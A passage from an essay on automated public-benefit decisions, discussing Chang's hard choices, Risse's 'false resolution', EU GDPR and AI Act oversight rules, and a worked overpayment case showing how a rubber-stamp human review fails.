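Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, would leave people to make the choices that reasons do not settle. She argues that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better, although we tend to assume they are. For example, someone might find a career in law neither better nor worse than one in graphic design. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year would make law the better choice, and usually it does not. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they differ in kind but belong to the same neighbourhood of value. Flipping a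 coin would be reasonable if the only problem were missing information or a vague word, but Chang thinks that in a hard choice the way the options compare never makes it reasonable by itself. She thinks people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before.

Chang does not want to confine machines to giving advice, since banks' algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. She wants designers to build machines that recognise a hard choice and pass it to a person, which she calls "machine-human hybrid intelligence" in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). But a machine that mistakes a hard choice for an easy one will not pass it on. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options that have no common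 measure, and that adding a human overseer is not enough in many settings.

Chang's proposal also suits choices between options that are on a par, which is not the neighbours' difficulty. Daniel thinks the tax on the rich is unjust, so he does not think that taxing and not taxing them are on a par. An official who commits her office to one conception of hardship also needs the authority to do so, because she binds thousands of claimants, whereas someone who commits herself to law rather than design binds only herself.

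The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse expects disputes over fundamental concepts to last, because each main position can survive the best arguments against it and sharper definitions do not produce agreement. Governments still have to act, and the danger he sees is "false resolution", in which officials adopt a working definition for convenience and everyone gradually comes to treat it as the truth. To prevent this, he wants laws to admit the uncertainty, to expire or face compulsory review, and to assign duties to identifiable developers, deployers and operators. Where the state uses coercion, as in criminal justice and immigration, he would forbid the state to delegate human accountability at all, and he does not count a "human in the loop" checkbox as accountability. When mistakes are grave and hard to reverse, including the denial of essential benefits, he would put protecting the person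 ahead of the best overall result.

Revision causes problems because people plan around rules, and a family that lost its claim in March will feel cheated if the definition changes in October. Expiry dates also achieve little if ministers renew a definition without reviewing it. But the approach can work even for dignity. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that human dignity entitles everyone to the minimum they need to live and take some part in social life. The court didn't set an amount, but it faulted the existing benefit rates because the legislature could not properly justify them. It told the legislature to calculate new rates by an open and consistent method, keep them up to date and provide for unusual needs. Elected politicians still chose the amount, and anyone could check how they had reached it.

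### What European law requires

European Union law already requires some human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

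Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee approve every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation about hardship could count as the decision, even if a person gives the final approval. The court added in February 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a result.

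The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what an overseer must be able to do. Its stricter rules for "high-risk" systems cover those that assess eligibility for public benefits or help courts interpret the law, with exceptions for minor preparatory tasks. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation that uses the system must give them the necessary training and authority. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these uses until 2 December 2027.

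These laws ensure that a person can review the case, but they do not specify whose interpretation of "undue hardship" that person should apply.

### Five questions about a claim of undue hardship

Suppose the office paid Leah, a part-time cleaner, £2,400 too much because a clerk entered her hours wrongly. The law requires the office to recover overpayments unless this would cause "undue hardship", a term the law does not define. The office proposes to take £60 a month for 40 months. After rent, food, heating and travel to work, Leah has £75 a month left, and she spends £65 of it on train fares to visit her father in a care home. A model reads her file and recommends recovery, on the grounds that she could still meet her essential needs. An officer has to approve the recommendation.

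He has 90 files to get through in seven and a half hours, so he can spend five minutes on each. His screen shows a summary of Leah's letter that describes the visits as "non-essential travel". He can agree with the model in one click, but to disagree he must write a page of reasons and get a manager's signature. He checks the arithmetic, finds it correct and clicks. Leah receives a letter stating that an officer has reviewed her case.

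The officer was conscientious, but his check failed because it didn't cover the disputed question of whether hardship is undue if it stops a woman from seeing her father. Classing the fares as non-essential, as the model did, had already decided that question, and the summary didn't show him this. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in such posts can become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame. Doubling the officer's time would help only if he also saw Leah's letter and was allowed to interpret "undue" differently from the model.

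Before it bought the system, the office should have asked five questions.

1. Is the term contested in this use?
2. Must someone fix its meaning now?
3. Who has the authority to fix it?
4. Can the people it affects challenge it?
5. When will someone reopen it?

The size of the overpayment is a matter of fact, and "hardship" is mostly vague. "Undue" is contested, because if its meaning were simply stipulated, people who favoured another reading would think the answer wrong. Whether hardship is undue could depend on whether the claimant could still afford necessities, whether she could still lead an ordinary life among other people, or whether the debt is her own fault. These readings lead to the same decision on some claims but not on others.

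| Claim | Necessities | Ordinary life | Fault | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office made a mistake, and repayment would cost the claimant her home | Undue | Undue | Undue | The program can cancel the debt |
| Leah | Not undue | Undue | Undue | A person |
| The claimant hid a well-paid job and has £20,000 in savings | Not undue | Not undue | Not undue | The program can propose recovery, and a person confirms the facts |

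The office can safely hand over more where all the readings agree. It can let the program cancel debts by itself, but not refuse to cancel them, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her home, while a wrong cancellation costs the public some money. This only works if the list of readings is complete and the program has the facts right, so officers should also decide a random sample of the easy claims from the original papers, which would also keep them in practice.

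Leah's case may not need a general answer. The office could take £10 a month, which would leave her exactly enough for the fares. Recovering the money would then take twenty years, so the office might sensibly write off the debt instead. But it has thousands of other overpayments to deal with, and if it doesn't settle on one meaning, each officer will choose their own, or they will all use the model's.

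Parliament has the authority to define the phrase or to let a minister do so, and tribunals can interpret whatever they leave open. The supplier has no such authority, but it in effect defined the phrase when it set up the model to sort spending into essential and non-essential. An officer may apply a reading to Leah's case but may not choose one for the whole country. Until Parliament, a minister or a tribunal settles the meaning, a model could collect past tribunal decisions and write the best case for each reading, for claimants' groups and the treasury to correct.

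Leah cannot challenge a reading of "undue" she has never seen. Her letter should state which reading the office applied, what the main alternative is and whether it would have changed the result. The person who hears her objection should have read what she wrote and have the power to reverse the decision, and the office should take no money in the meantime. She also needs access to an independent tribunal, because an officer who can correct a mistake about her fares may have no power to change how the office interprets "undue".

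The office should set a date for reconsidering the reading, perhaps in two years, and decide in advance what would bring the date forward, such as tribunals overturning more than one refusal in five. If the reading changes, people refused under the old one deserve to have their cases reconsidered, so the office has to record which reading each refusal relied on. It should not take a low number of appeals as a sign that the reading is right, because someone with £15 a month left over may not be able to afford the train to the tribunal.
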